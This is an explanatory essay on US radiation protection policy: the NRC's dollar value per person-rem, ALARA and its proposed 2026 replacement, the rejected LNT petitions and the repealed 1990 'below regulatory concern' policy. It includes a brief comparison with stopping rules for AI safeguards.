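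### A price for each unit of dose

The usual economic answer is to keep spending until averting one more unit of dose costs more than that unit is worth. The unit is normally the person-rem, or 10 person-mSv, which is one rem to one person or a hundredth of a rem to each of a hundred people. The NRC calculates its value like this:

**value of averting one person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of fatal cancer per person-rem**

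The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, added up until the reductions amount to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $126 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $12.6 million. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page multiplies that figure by a cancer risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem to get $7,300 per person-rem in 2025 dollars. It also gives low and high values of $4,300 and $10,700 for checking how much the choice matters.

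The method comes from NUREG-1530, a report that the NRC first issued in 1995 and revised in 2022. In 1975 the agency had found published estimates from $10 to $980 per person-rem, saw no consensus, and adopted $1,000 as an interim figure. It raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) in 2022. The figure covers only deaths from cancer and excludes property damage and cancers that people survive. The NRC doesn't apply it to doses high enough to kill someone quickly.

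Suppose the hospital in the earlier ALARA example has ten technicians who each receive 10 mSv (1 rem) a year, for a total of 1,000 person-mSv (100 person-rem) over ten years. The hospital can take three steps, each of which halves the remaining dose. The costs are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

| Step | Cost | Dose averted in ten years, person-mSv (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem | Value of the dose averted |
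|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead screen | $20,000 | 500 (50) | $400 | $365,000 |
| Remote handling tools | $150,000 | 250 (25) | $6,000 | $182,500 |
| Rebuilding the wing | $2,000,000 | 125 (12.5) | $160,000 | $91,250 |

The hospital should buy the screen and the tools and leave the wing as it is. Each technician will then receive 25 mSv (2.5 rem) over the ten years, which under LNT carries about a 1 in 690 chance of a fatal cancer. Under the rule, that risk is acceptable because reducing it further would cost too much.

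The hospital has to judge each step separately. If the tools cost $250,000, they would come to $10,000 per person-rem and fail the test, but someone who averaged them with the screen would get $3,600 and buy them. Whether the tools pass also depends on the dollar value placed on avoiding a person-rem. At $6,000 per person-rem, they pass with the NRC's main figure and fail with its low one. They would also fail if the hospital gave a 50% chance to the theory that such doses do no harm, since that halves the value to $3,650. The screen and the wing are clear enough cases that these choices don't change their results.

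The linear no-threshold (LNT) model can justify endless spending on dose reduction only when it is used without a price for each unit of dose avoided. Setting a price gives a definite stopping point, because each halving of the dose is worth half as much as the one before and usually costs more.

Once routine releases from a planned nuclear power plant are low enough, the NRC's rules don't require the company designing it to add equipment to reduce them further if that would cost more than $1,000 per person-rem averted among people living within 50 miles. The NRC set this figure in 1975 as an interim value and had still not updated it in 2022.

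### Breyer's last 10%

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, thought that American regulators regularly spent too much money reducing risks that were already small. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he called the cause "tunnel vision". An agency divides its work so that each official conscientiously pursues a single goal, and their combined effort goes so far that it does more harm than good. Removing the last 10% of a risk can cost a great deal and bring little benefit, even though the first 90% may be fairly cheap to remove.

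Breyer's best-known example came from his own court. A toxic waste site in New Hampshire had been mostly cleaned up, and all but one of the companies involved had settled with the government. The last company was contesting a further $9.3 million to incinerate soil that contained small amounts of industrial chemicals. The case had lasted ten years and produced a 40,000-page record. According to Breyer, the parties seemed to agree that the site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played and nobody expected houses to be built. At $3 million per statistical life, the value the NRC adopted two years after his book was published, the work would have needed to prevent about three deaths to justify its cost.

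Breyer also reprinted a table of federal rules' costs per death prevented, which ranged from about $100,000 to trillions of dollars. The table is much weaker evidence. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling traced such figures to John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office. She found that agencies had never put many of the most expensive rules into effect. Morrall had also replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with much lower ones of his own, and had discounted future lives at 10% a year. At that rate, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about a seventeenth of one prevented today. Since cancers take decades to develop, discounting made rules against carcinogens look especially wasteful.

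Morrall published a new list in 2003, limited to rules that agencies had actually issued, and still found very large differences in cost per life saved. Many economists would also defend some discounting, on the grounds that money not spent today could grow and save more lives later. But the results depend heavily on the discount rate, and 10% is high. Heinzerling's criticism should make readers distrust the extreme entries in the table and any claim about how wasteful regulation is on average. It doesn't apply to the New Hampshire case, where the parties supplied the numbers. But one lawsuit can't show how common such cases are, and companies are more likely to go to court over the last stage of a cleanup when it is unusually expensive.

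### Why companies pay more than the NRC's value

Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avert a person-rem. In its July 2026 proposal to remove ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") from its rules, the NRC found that their benchmarks generally exceed its own value by a significant margin. It also concluded that the test of reasonableness had gradually turned into an expectation that companies use any available way of reducing dose, however small the benefit.

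The NRC partly blamed the threat of enforcement for unnecessary spending. Because there is no agreed figure for what is reasonable, a manager who stops early may have to defend the decision to an inspector who disagrees. Buying unnecessary shielding is safer for the manager because it only wastes the company's money.

Still, a high benchmark doesn't prove that a company is overspending. In 2022, the NRC looked at why companies use higher figures than its own and called the reasons valid. Suppose a plant limits a specialist welder to 20 mSv (2 rem) a year and has to pay $30,000 for a replacement once he reaches that dose. Each rem he avoids saves the plant $15,000 in labour, on top of the NRC's $7,300 for the benefit to his health. A benchmark of $22,300 per rem would then be sensible, although it is about three times the NRC's. The agency expected companies to keep using higher figures and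 noted that these didn't necessarily conflict with its own, which cover health alone. To show waste, it would have to separate the labour savings from the rest of a company's benchmark.

In a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues likewise argued that "reasonably achievable" had come to mean "as low as possible". They cited how low doses now are as evidence. At the US Energy Department, only 22% of monitored workers received any measurable dose in 2023, and those who did averaged 0.5 mSv (50 mrem), 1% of the legal limit. At commercial light-water reactors in 2022, 58% had no measurable dose and nobody exceeded 30 mSv (3 rem).

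Low doses could also mean that ALARA has worked well and cheaply, so these figures don't show overspending either. They do show that there is little left to gain. By the NRC's value, eliminating a worker's annual dose of 0.5 mSv is worth $365 a year, so a new measure that protects only one such worker should cost less than that. The calculation doesn't apply to precautions that also prevent accidents, since their benefit includes the large doses they prevent.

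Some specialists outside the NRC share its view of how companies apply the rule. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that he approves of ALARA at its core but that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. The Environmental Protection Network, a group that draws on former EPA staff, argued in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that the agency could issue guidance with explicit stopping criteria instead of removing the duty. The NRC considered a clarification and decided that it wouldn't solve the problem permanently. The Breakthrough Institute's *Drawing the Line* proposes a different stopping point, exempting doses below 1 mSv (100 mrem) from ALARA. Such a cutoff is simpler to apply than a price, but it doesn't account for how many people receive the dose or how cheaply someone could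 prevent it.

### What the $9.5 million leaves out

If companies have been buying every available measure, ending the practice should save a lot of money. The NRC expects its whole package of changes, of which dropping ALARA is only one, to save the industry about $9.53 million a year. The Environmental Protection Network calculated that this comes to about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licences. It put the total saving, including what regulators would save, at about 0.02% of the roughly $49 billion a year in nuclear electricity and decommissioning work. It argued from these numbers that there can't be many cases of serious harm from excessive caution.

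Much of the estimated saving may come from less paperwork. The NRC expects the new rules to cut record-keeping and reporting by about 37,300 hours a year, nearly 90% of it in industrial radiography, which uses radiation to inspect things like welds. If an hour of this work costs companies $164, as it does the NRC, they would save $6.1 million a year, almost two thirds of the industry's total saving.

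The NRC could not, however, estimate shielding costs. One of the newer calculation methods that the proposal would allow gives doses about 30% lower for the same radiation, so a company could meet the same limit with thinner walls. According to a passage of the draft analysis that the Environmental Protection Network quotes, designs vary too much for a meaningful general figure, though the NRC expects direct savings. Companies may also keep their present programmes, so their savings on dose reduction depend on what they choose to stop doing.

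Estimates for future reactors are much larger and much less certain. The Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* estimates possible savings on new construction of $200 million to $40 billion through 2050, depending on how many reactors companies build and how far they adapt the designs. Spread over 25 years, that is $8 million to $1.6 billion a year. The low end is close to the NRC's figure, and the high end is far larger.

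The NRC's estimate also omits the harm from any extra radiation. As quoted by the Environmental Protection Network, its draft analysis lists greater exposure of workers and the public under "benefits". The NRC describes the possible health effects as "of unknown magnitude" but expects them to be minimal. The critics reasonably object that an agency that still accepts a linear model should estimate the harm from added dose and count it as a cost.

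The NRC prices a person-rem at $7,300, so about 1,300 additional person-rem (13,000 person-mSv) a year would cancel the industry's whole saving. Under LNT, that much dose would cause about three deaths every four years. Divided among 17,000 licences, it is less than 0.8 person-mSv (0.08 person-rem) per licence, which is below the annual legal limit for a single member of the public. The increase could well be smaller, especially if most companies change nothing, but without an estimate nobody can say whether the proposal passes the test that the NRC wants companies to apply.

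Higher wages could also offset some of the savings. Bahadori told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" compared with operating costs, and that workers might demand more pay if their doses rose or if they merely came to see the job as riskier. That possibility would be hard for the NRC to dismiss, because its value of a statistical life comes largely from studies of the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

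The $9.53 million figure therefore isn't enough to determine how much ALARA costs. It fits poorly with the claim that the duty heavily burdens existing companies, but the largest possible savings are in shielding and new designs, for which the NRC has no figure.

### Stopping rules for AI safeguards

The closest equivalent to ALARA in AI law is probably in the European Union's AI Act (2024). For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". Taken alone, that would be stricter than ALARA, because many technically feasible measures are absurdly expensive. But the Act also calls for an appropriate balance in choosing measures, and allows a provider to stop once it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or what a further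 reduction is worth.

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to match their efforts to the risk and to reduce it until it is "acceptable" by their own criteria. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model rated High. Both have a stopping point in principle, but "acceptable" and "sufficiently" are loose enough that a company can stop early or, out of caution, keep adding filters, much as the NRC says its licensees add shielding.

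A price would be harder to set for AI than for radiation. The earlier worked example allowed a model to add 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. That is 0.1 expected deaths a year, or $1.26 million at the NRC's value of a statistical life. A filter that halved the risk would be worth $630,000 a year, which the developer would have to weigh against the cost of running it and the harm to biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks. The developer might well decide not to reduce the risk any further. If the attack could instead start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the same filter would be worth $6.3 billion a year. The filter's value differs by a factor of 10,000 between these two cases, compared with a factor of 2.5 between the NRC's high and low values for a person-rem.

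## Whether conservative defaults are ever revised

Between 1991 and 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned down nearly all requests to tighten or loosen its radiation rules. American radiation rules are a good test of the claim, often made by critics of cautious regulation, that agencies tighten precautionary rules whenever a new worry comes up but hardly ever relax them, so caution builds up over the decades.

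### Requests for stricter rules

The NRC's 1991 rules cut the annual dose limit for the public from 5 mSv (500 mrem) to 1 mSv (100 mrem), following the ICRP's newer recommendation. They left the annual limit for workers at 50 mSv (5 rem), although the ICRP was moving to 20 mSv (2 rem).

According to the NRC's 2026 proposal, its staff began work in 2002 on an update to match the ICRP's next recommendations, which came out in 2007. In April 2012, after years of consultation, the staff took a plan to the commissioners who run the agency. The commissioners let the staff prepare new methods for calculating doses, but refused to let them develop a case for a lower dose limit for workers.

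In July 2014 the NRC requested public comment on the rest of the update. It received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most did not support the revision, largely because the writers doubted that the safety gain would justify the cost. In December 2016, after more than fourteen years of work, the NRC concluded that its existing rules gave adequate protection and dropped the project without issuing a new rule.

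The limit for the lens of the eye, 150 mSv (15 rem) a year, hasn't changed either. It is based on the assumption that cataracts occur only above a threshold dose. The ICRP now puts that threshold at about 0.5 gray, and some research suggests cataracts may occur by chance, as cancer does. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an expert body chartered by Congress, recommended cutting the limit to 50 mSv (5 rem). The NRC considers the findings preliminary and points out that its yearly limit is less than half the ICRP's threshold. But if damage to the lens adds up over time, a worker who received the full limit from x-rays every year would pass 0.5 gray in the fourth year.

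On this evidence, tightening is not easy at all.

### The petitions against the linear model

In February 2015, the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its rules on LNT, from Carol Marcus, the health physicist Mark Miller, and Mohan Doss with several co-signers. The petitioners thought the rules were far too strict, arguing that radiation has a safe threshold and that small doses may be good for people.

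The petitioners wanted to let workers receive up to 100 mSv (10 rem) a year if the dose came gradually, and to apply the same limit to the public, which would have raised the public limit a hundredfold. They also wanted to abolish the lower limits for pregnant women and children and to delete ALARA, arguing that there is no point in reducing a harmless dose. If LNT is right, a person who received 100 mSv a year for 70 years would face an added lifetime risk of about 35%.

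The NRC took six and a half years to answer and denied all three petitions in August 2021. *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) gives its reasons. The agency found that some studies supported the petitioners and others supported LNT, but it found no convincing evidence of a threshold. It gave significant weight to the views of four expert bodies, including the ICRP and the US National Academy of Sciences, which all favoured keeping the model. The NRC added that it uses LNT as a basis for rules, not to assess the actual risk of low doses. These rules meet its legal duty of "adequate protection" and can be applied to power plants, hospitals and industrial radiographers alike.

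The NRC was right to deny these petitions. Even serious doubt about LNT comes nowhere near justifying a hundredfold increase in the public limit. But the agency applied a standard hardly any petitioner could have met. It repeated its 1991 point that the effect of very low doses is generally impossible to determine, then denied the petitions for lack of convincing evidence about that effect.

The agreement among expert bodies is also weaker support than it looks, because experts can agree that an assumption is prudent without having shown that it is true. The ICRP's 1977 recommendations, on which the NRC largely based its 1991 rules, presented the straight line as one of several "simplifying assumptions" for the purposes of protection.

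### Why the rules stayed where they were

The worker limit has therefore not changed since 1991, although some people wanted to more than halve it and others to double it. Companies seem to have become stricter about keeping doses well below the limit, though the evidence is mainly the NRC's own account, given while it was arguing for the removal of ALARA. If that account is correct, caution increased, but only where nobody had to change a rule. Managers and inspectors can raise their expectations of what is "reasonable" a little every year, whereas changing a numerical limit requires a formal rulemaking.

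A formal change is difficult because whoever wants one has to make the case for it, and the evidence they would need about low doses can't be obtained. The Health Physics Society, a professional association that the NRC quoted in its denial, holds that scientists can estimate the risk with reasonable certainty only at doses orders of magnitude above the limits for the public.

The same lack of evidence may have weakened the case for a lower worker limit, since nobody could identify the workers whose lives it would save. ALARA also kept doses so low that few workers were near the existing limit, which may have made a stricter one look unnecessary.

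Officials also have more reason to fear making a rule too lax than keeping one too strict. If the NRC relaxes a rule and a cluster of cancers later appears near a power plant, people will blame the agency, even if the cluster is a coincidence. If it keeps a rule that is too strict, many customers pay more for electricity and some reactors are never built, and few people will trace either effect to a particular official. This would help explain why the petitions failed. But officials who mainly feared blame should have welcomed a lower worker limit in 2012, and the commissioners refused even to consider one.

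US law also favours existing rules. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency repealing a rule must give a reasoned explanation, and a fuller one than it would need for not acting in the first place. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the court added that an agency must give a more detailed justification when its new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact. Tightening rules also requires justification. Before the NRC imposes a new requirement on an existing reactor, it must normally show that the change would substantially improve safety and that the benefit justifies the cost.

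Finally, companies have already paid to train staff, write procedures and buy shielding to comply with the current rules. Even a sensible revision would mean doing some of this again, so they have little reason to campaign for one. Most of the objections to the 2014 update were about having to redo this work.

All of these obstacles except the fear of blame make an existing rule harder to change, whether it is strict or lenient. That fits the NRC's decisions from 1991 to 2021 better than the idea that caution only increases.

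Defaults are easier to revise when experiments can test them, as they can for some chemicals. Chloroform forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. The EPA's goal for chloroform in drinking water was zero, on the assumption that no amount was safe. Experiments then indicated that it causes tumours in rodents only at doses high enough to kill cells, because the surviving cells must keep dividing to replace them. The EPA accepted this evidence in 1998 but kept the goal at zero while it consulted further. A federal appeals court struck down the goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* in 2000, because the law required the agency to use the best available science. The EPA adopted a goal of 70 micrograms per litre in 2006. The change took eight years and a lawsuit even with good evidence of a threshold, and the people who petitioned the NRC about radiation had no comparable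 evidence.

### The executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. One aim was to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Section 5(b) of the order, as the NRC quotes it, requires the agency to "reconsider reliance on" LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", under which a company would not have to reduce doses that were already below a fixed number. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline for the new rules as 23 November 2026, 18 months after the order.

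The Energy Department and one of its laboratories acted before the NRC did. In a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues argued for eliminating ALARA and, according to Nuclear News, recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public. In January 2026 the department removed ALARA from its own radiation rules. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it adopted no direct replacement, and its reasons included reducing "economic and operational burdens".

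The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026, less than 14 months after the order. Its view of the science had not changed. In 2021 it called LNT a sound basis for its rules, and in 2026 it still found insufficient evidence to refute the model. In 2021 it also defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. It still considers that description correct, but now says that companies and inspectors haven't applied ALARA that way in practice and that the order is an opportunity to fix this.

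The speed was probably due mostly to the order itself. It shifted the burden of proof from critics to the NRC, which now had to justify keeping its rules. Officials who relaxed a rule could also say that the president had asked them to.

### Why the NRC kept the linear model

The order couldn't produce the missing evidence, and the NRC kept the LNT model. It acknowledged that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, and that the margin of error at such doses includes zero harm. But it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready" alternative.

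The agency also rejected the kind of fixed limits the order had asked it to consider, because these would require a threshold dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. In a 2012 paper, NRC staff had argued that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm, and they thought both unlikely. *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies of Populations Exposed to Low-Dose, High-Energy Photon Radiation*, a 2020 analysis that the agency also cited, examined studies of people who had received 100 mSv (10 rem) or less and concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv (1 rem).

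A threshold at a fifth of the dose a worker may legally receive in a single year might mean that many public exposures are harmless, but it wouldn't make the worker limit safe.

The NRC therefore proposes to keep what it calls the "linear dose response model" while dropping the emphasis on the lack of a threshold. This makes more sense as a change in risk management than as science, because a straight line that starts at zero has no threshold. The NRC would go on assuming that a small dose carries a small risk, but would no longer use that assumption to push companies to reduce every dose they can.

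### What would replace ALARA

The replacement is a "graded approach to dose management", in which duties begin at fixed doses. The NRC gives these examples:

| Expected dose in a year | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv (100 mrem) | The company trains the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv (500 mrem) | It also monitors that worker's dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv (5 rem) | It must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
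| Member of the public, below 0.25 mSv (25 mrem) | No further analysis |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv (25 mrem) or more | The company compares the cost of more protection with its benefit |

The two rows for the public describe one acceptable method, but a company could propose another. Most duties towards workers already exist, as do the requirements for surveys, warning signs and controlled access that apply at every dose.

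The main addition in the planned guidance is a cost limit, which would let a company turn down a protective measure that cost more than a reasonable amount per person-rem averted. The NRC's example is $5,200, its standard value in 2014 dollars. For workers, the new system would look a lot like ALARA with a point at which dose reduction could stop, and the NRC says it wants to restore ALARA's original intent.

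The change is bigger for the public. The 0.25 mSv cutoff doesn't depend on how many people receive the dose. If a company exposed 5,000 people to 0.2 mSv (20 mrem) each, it wouldn't have to do the analysis, even though the total would be 1,000 person-mSv (100 person-rem) and averting it would be worth $520,000 a year at the value in the NRC's example. The analysis would be required if ten people received 0.3 mSv (30 mrem) each, although averting that dose would be worth only $1,560. The cutoff is also close to a policy that some doses are negligible, which the NRC tried to adopt in 1990 and later had to give up.

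The main dose limits would stay the same, but companies would have more ways to exceed them. A worker could exceed certain yearly limits if the company took specified steps and the worker's dose over several years stayed within a cap. A company could also apply for a higher public limit, both for visitors to land it controls and for the general public.

All of these changes would be optional for existing companies, because a radiation programme that complies with the current rules would also comply with the new ones. Nobody would have to pay for a change they didn't want, which largely answers an objection that helped to stop the 2014 update.

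### Raising the figure for emissions

The NRC also proposes to raise the annual dose figure for air emissions, which applies to the most exposed member of the public, from 0.1 mSv (10 mrem) to 0.25 mSv (25 mrem). It proposes similar changes to its rules on releases from nuclear power plants.

A company below the new figure of 0.25 mSv would only have to keep yearly records for inspectors. A company at or above it would have to report every year and consider any corrective measure that was worth its cost. If no measure was, the company could propose a higher figure for itself, below the public dose limit of 1 mSv. The new figure would therefore trigger action, but a company could lawfully stay above it.

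The NRC estimates that 70 years at the present figure would add about 0.04 fatal cancers per 100 people, and 70 years at the new one about 0.09. The difference is about 1 in 1,900 for someone who received these doses, but very few people would, because the calculation is for a hypothetical person whose diet and habits expose them to as much of the plant's radioactivity as possible. The EPA looked at emissions from 412 facilities and found that most caused doses of no more than 0.01 mSv (1 mrem) a year, and none caused more than 0.1 mSv.

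These results are reassuring about the danger, but they make it harder to see who needs the change. If facilities already meet the old figure, the new one can't save them much on filters. The benefit would have to come from less reporting, or from new facilities that would otherwise struggle to meet 0.1 mSv.

The NRC can't settle the matter alone. The EPA leaves these emissions to the NRC under the Clean Air Act because it has found that the NRC's rules protect the public with an "ample margin of safety". The NRC thinks a figure of 0.25 mSv could still support that finding. If the EPA disagreed, companies might have to answer to both agencies, which the present arrangement was meant to avoid. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* calls the ALARA review a legitimate opportunity to modernise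 but argues that the NRC has to coordinate it with other federal law.

### Supporters and critics

The proposal's most prominent defender is the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, he says the agency is not abandoning radiation protection or asking anyone to accept unnecessary risk. He told Jennifer McDermott of the Associated Press that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity". McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that he doesn't expect major changes at today's large reactors. He thinks the companies designing smaller ones could move faster if they knew exactly what the rules required.

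The obvious worry is that doses will creep up towards the limits. According to McDermott, the NRC answers that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that other standards and industry practice will remain. The first point is hard to accept in the case of workers. Someone who received the full 50 mSv every year for 40 years would face an added risk of about 8%, using the ICRP's figure for adults of 4.2% per sievert. Hardly anyone receives close to that today, partly because of ALARA. The second point is more convincing, at least for existing companies, which already have programmes in place and often save on labour by keeping doses low. It is weaker for companies that have yet to build anything.

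Critics include the Environmental Protection Network, which called the changes "deeply flawed" and wanted the NRC to redo them entirely or abandon them. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Scientific American), Pappas (2026) warned that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses, though she found the effect on their health unclear. Exchange Monitor's *NRC Chair stands by proposed radiation protection standard changes* reported more than 2,301 public comments and said many environmental and labour groups had urged people to write in, arguing that the changes were inherently dangerous and would raise exposure limits. That overstates the proposal, since the general limits would stay the same, but the complaint has some basis because new exceptions would let some people lawfully receive more than they can now.

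The Nuclear Innovation Alliance promotes advanced reactors but supports the decision to keep LNT, so opinion doesn't divide neatly between the nuclear industry's supporters and opponents. McGuire, who explains the Alliance's position on its behalf, says it has concerns about other parts of the proposal. The Alliance had argued in February 2026 that any changes should rest on the best available science and protect the country's reputation for nuclear safety.

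The NRC allowed only 45 days for comments on the proposal, which ASNT, a society for people who inspect materials without damaging them, described as the first major revision of the radiation rules in 35 years. The NRC held a public meeting on 10 August. When asked for more time, it replied that 45 days was sufficient.

The rule may also be easier to reverse than a change based on new evidence. The NRC has kept its view of the science but changed its judgement about how much caution that science calls for. A later commission could change that judgement again if it explained why.

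In March 2026 the NRC still expected to meet the order's November deadline. By 1 September the expected date for the final radiation rule had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). On that schedule, ALARA would still be in force in December 2026.

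## The failed attempt to declare some radiation doses negligible

In 1990 the NRC went further than its 2026 proposal would. It published dose levels below which it could release radioactive material from its control altogether. Such a level is a negligible-risk floor, meaning a risk or dose below which a regulator takes no further interest. The NRC called it "below regulatory concern". Congress had asked for such a policy but revoked it two years later.

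### A law about waste

In 1980 Congress made each state responsible for disposing of the low-level radioactive waste produced there, such as contaminated tools and overalls. The Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Amendments Act of 1985 added deadlines and penalties. In the same act, Congress told the NRC to set up a procedure for exempting particular kinds of waste with so little radioactivity "as to be below regulatory concern".

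The NRC responded in August 1986 with a policy statement on how companies could apply. According to Geer's 1991 law review note *Below Regulatory Concern*, the main conditions were that nobody should receive more than "a few millirem" a year (a few hundredths of a millisievert), that the collective dose should be small, and that nobody was likely to recycle the waste.

About 30% of nuclear power plants' low-level waste by volume might have qualified, according to estimates the NRC (1990) cited in a letter to the town of Lincoln, Massachusetts, which wanted Congress to repeal the provision. The industry estimated that this waste contained about 0.01% of the radioactivity. But by June 1990 no company had applied. The newsletter Inside N.R.C. reported that companies feared the public reaction.

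Meanwhile the NRC was working on a policy that would cover more than waste, and its staff disagreed about which dose level to use. An NRC document index records that in September 1988 the agency's materials office rejected a level of 0.1 mSv (10 mrem) a year and accepted one of 0.01 mSv (1 mrem).

### What the 1990 policy allowed

The commissioners adopted both levels. The official text, in the Federal Register (1990), took effect on the day of publication, 3 July. It uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, with a risk of fatal cancer of 5 in 10,000 per rem:

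| Level | What it applied to | Risk under LNT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mSv (10 mrem) a year | Average dose to the most exposed group from one exempted practice | About 1 in 2,900 over 70 years |
| 0.01 mSv (1 mrem) a year | The same, for widely distributed items such as consumer products and recycled materials (an interim level) | About 1 in 29,000 over 70 years |
| 10,000 person-mSv (1,000 person-rem) a year | Total dose to everyone exposed to one practice | Half a death a year |
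| 0.001 mSv (0.1 mrem) a year | Individual doses too small to count towards that total | About 1 in 290,000 over 70 years |

The policy covered four kinds of practice: releasing land and buildings for unrestricted use, selling consumer products that contain a little radioactive material, sending very low-level waste to unlicensed sites, and recycling slightly contaminated equipment and materials. For example, the owner of a closed plant might have sold the land to a housebuilder and the steel to a scrap dealer.

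To exempt a practice, the NRC would still have to write a rule or make a licensing decision. It could also exempt practices above these levels, case by case, if reducing doses further wasn't worthwhile.

The agency said that further reducing doses that were already below the levels wasn't worth the money, though it did not claim they were harmless. It also said that people already ignored similar differences in dose. For example, moving from Washington to Denver adds 0.6 to 0.7 mSv (60 to 70 mrem) a year of natural radiation, and a return flight across the country adds about 0.05 mSv (5 mrem).

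Commissioner James Curtiss supported having a policy but published a partial dissent. He pointed out that the collective level was ten times what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended, and roughly ten times the dose the public received in 1986 from the routine releases of all operating American reactors combined. He expected 5 to 10 people a year to suffer serious harm if the NRC exempted fifteen practices at that level.

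The chairman, Kenneth Carr, replied that Americans already accepted such doses from products the NRC had exempted. Smoke detectors gave the population 8,000 person-mSv (800 person-rem) a year, watches with luminous dials 12,000 (1,200), and lantern mantles containing thorium 86,000 (8,600). He also cited a United Nations scientific committee, which had written that a collective dose of a few hundred person-rem would most likely cause no deaths.

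Carr's last point is weaker than it sounds. If a single practice is expected to cause half a death a year, the chance that it causes no deaths is about 61% in any one year, but less than 1% over ten years.

### The opposition

States had begun to resist before the NRC issued its 1990 policy. By early June, according to Inside N.R.C., Maine, Minnesota and Iowa had passed laws to keep exempted waste out of ordinary landfills, and towns, cities or counties in five other states had adopted their own bans. The NRC's director of state programs warned the commissioners to expect more such measures if they adopted a final policy, but they voted for it anyway. Vermont and Pennsylvania also passed bans.

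Opponents expressed the small individual risks as numbers of deaths. Critical Mass, a project of the advocacy group Public Citizen, took a risk of 1 in 100,000 from an earlier draft of the policy and multiplied it by the American population to get 2,500 deaths. This assumed that everyone in the country would receive the dose that carried that risk. Under the final policy, a practice that gave 250 million people even 0.01 mSv each would have exceeded the collective dose level 250-fold, so the NRC would have needed a separate justification to exempt it.

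Cochran made a better argument in *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. He called the policy "a license to kill" because, by the NRC's figures, one exempted practice could cause a death every two years. He thought the true number was two to three times higher, because the agency counted only fatal cancers and halved the risk for doses received slowly.

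Cochran also noticed that the policy left the smallest doses out of the collective dose. If a long-lived radioactive gas spread around the northern hemisphere and gave 4 billion people just under 0.001 mSv a year each, LNT would predict about 200 deaths a year, but the collective dose under the policy would be zero. This is an extreme case, and the EPA already limited some releases of this kind. But it showed that the NRC was inconsistent in using LNT to work out the risk at its chosen levels and then ignoring part of what the model predicted.

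In Congress, Senator George Mitchell of Maine also attacked the policy a week after its publication, and Representative George Miller held a hearing where he said he could find "no plausible explanation" for it. He said the commissioners had overridden their own experts and ignored objections from the EPA, whose radiation office had called the proposed levels "totally inappropriate". Other critics in Congress warned that landfill owners might have to check every load of rubbish for radiation. Maine, Public Citizen and 28 other groups sued, complaining that the NRC had not let the public comment on the draft, although it had taken comments on an earlier version.

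The NRC held public meetings to explain itself. Its official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), describes a "firestorm of protest". People at the meetings repeatedly called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges.

### Moratorium and repeal

According to its own later account (NRC, 1993), the NRC announced in February 1991 that it would seek a consensus on how to apply the policy to waste, and put off decisions on waste exemptions in the meantime. In July it suspended the whole policy and invited the affected groups to help re-evaluate it. In December it gave up on reaching a consensus because it couldn't get all the groups to take part, and extended the suspension indefinitely.

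The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then revoked the 1986 and 1990 statements. It also confirmed that states could regulate the disposal of any low-level waste that the NRC exempted in future. The NRC formally withdrew the statements in August 1993. It kept its older power to exempt materials case by case, but no longer had a general dose threshold.

### Why the policy failed

The loss of state authority is the explanation with the most evidence. Several states passed laws before the 1990 dose levels were final, so they can't have been reacting mainly to those levels. They objected to having to accept exempted waste at all. In a letter to a House committee chairman, the NRC (1990) discussed two bills that would have let states set their own radiation rules for such waste. The 1992 act gave states that power.

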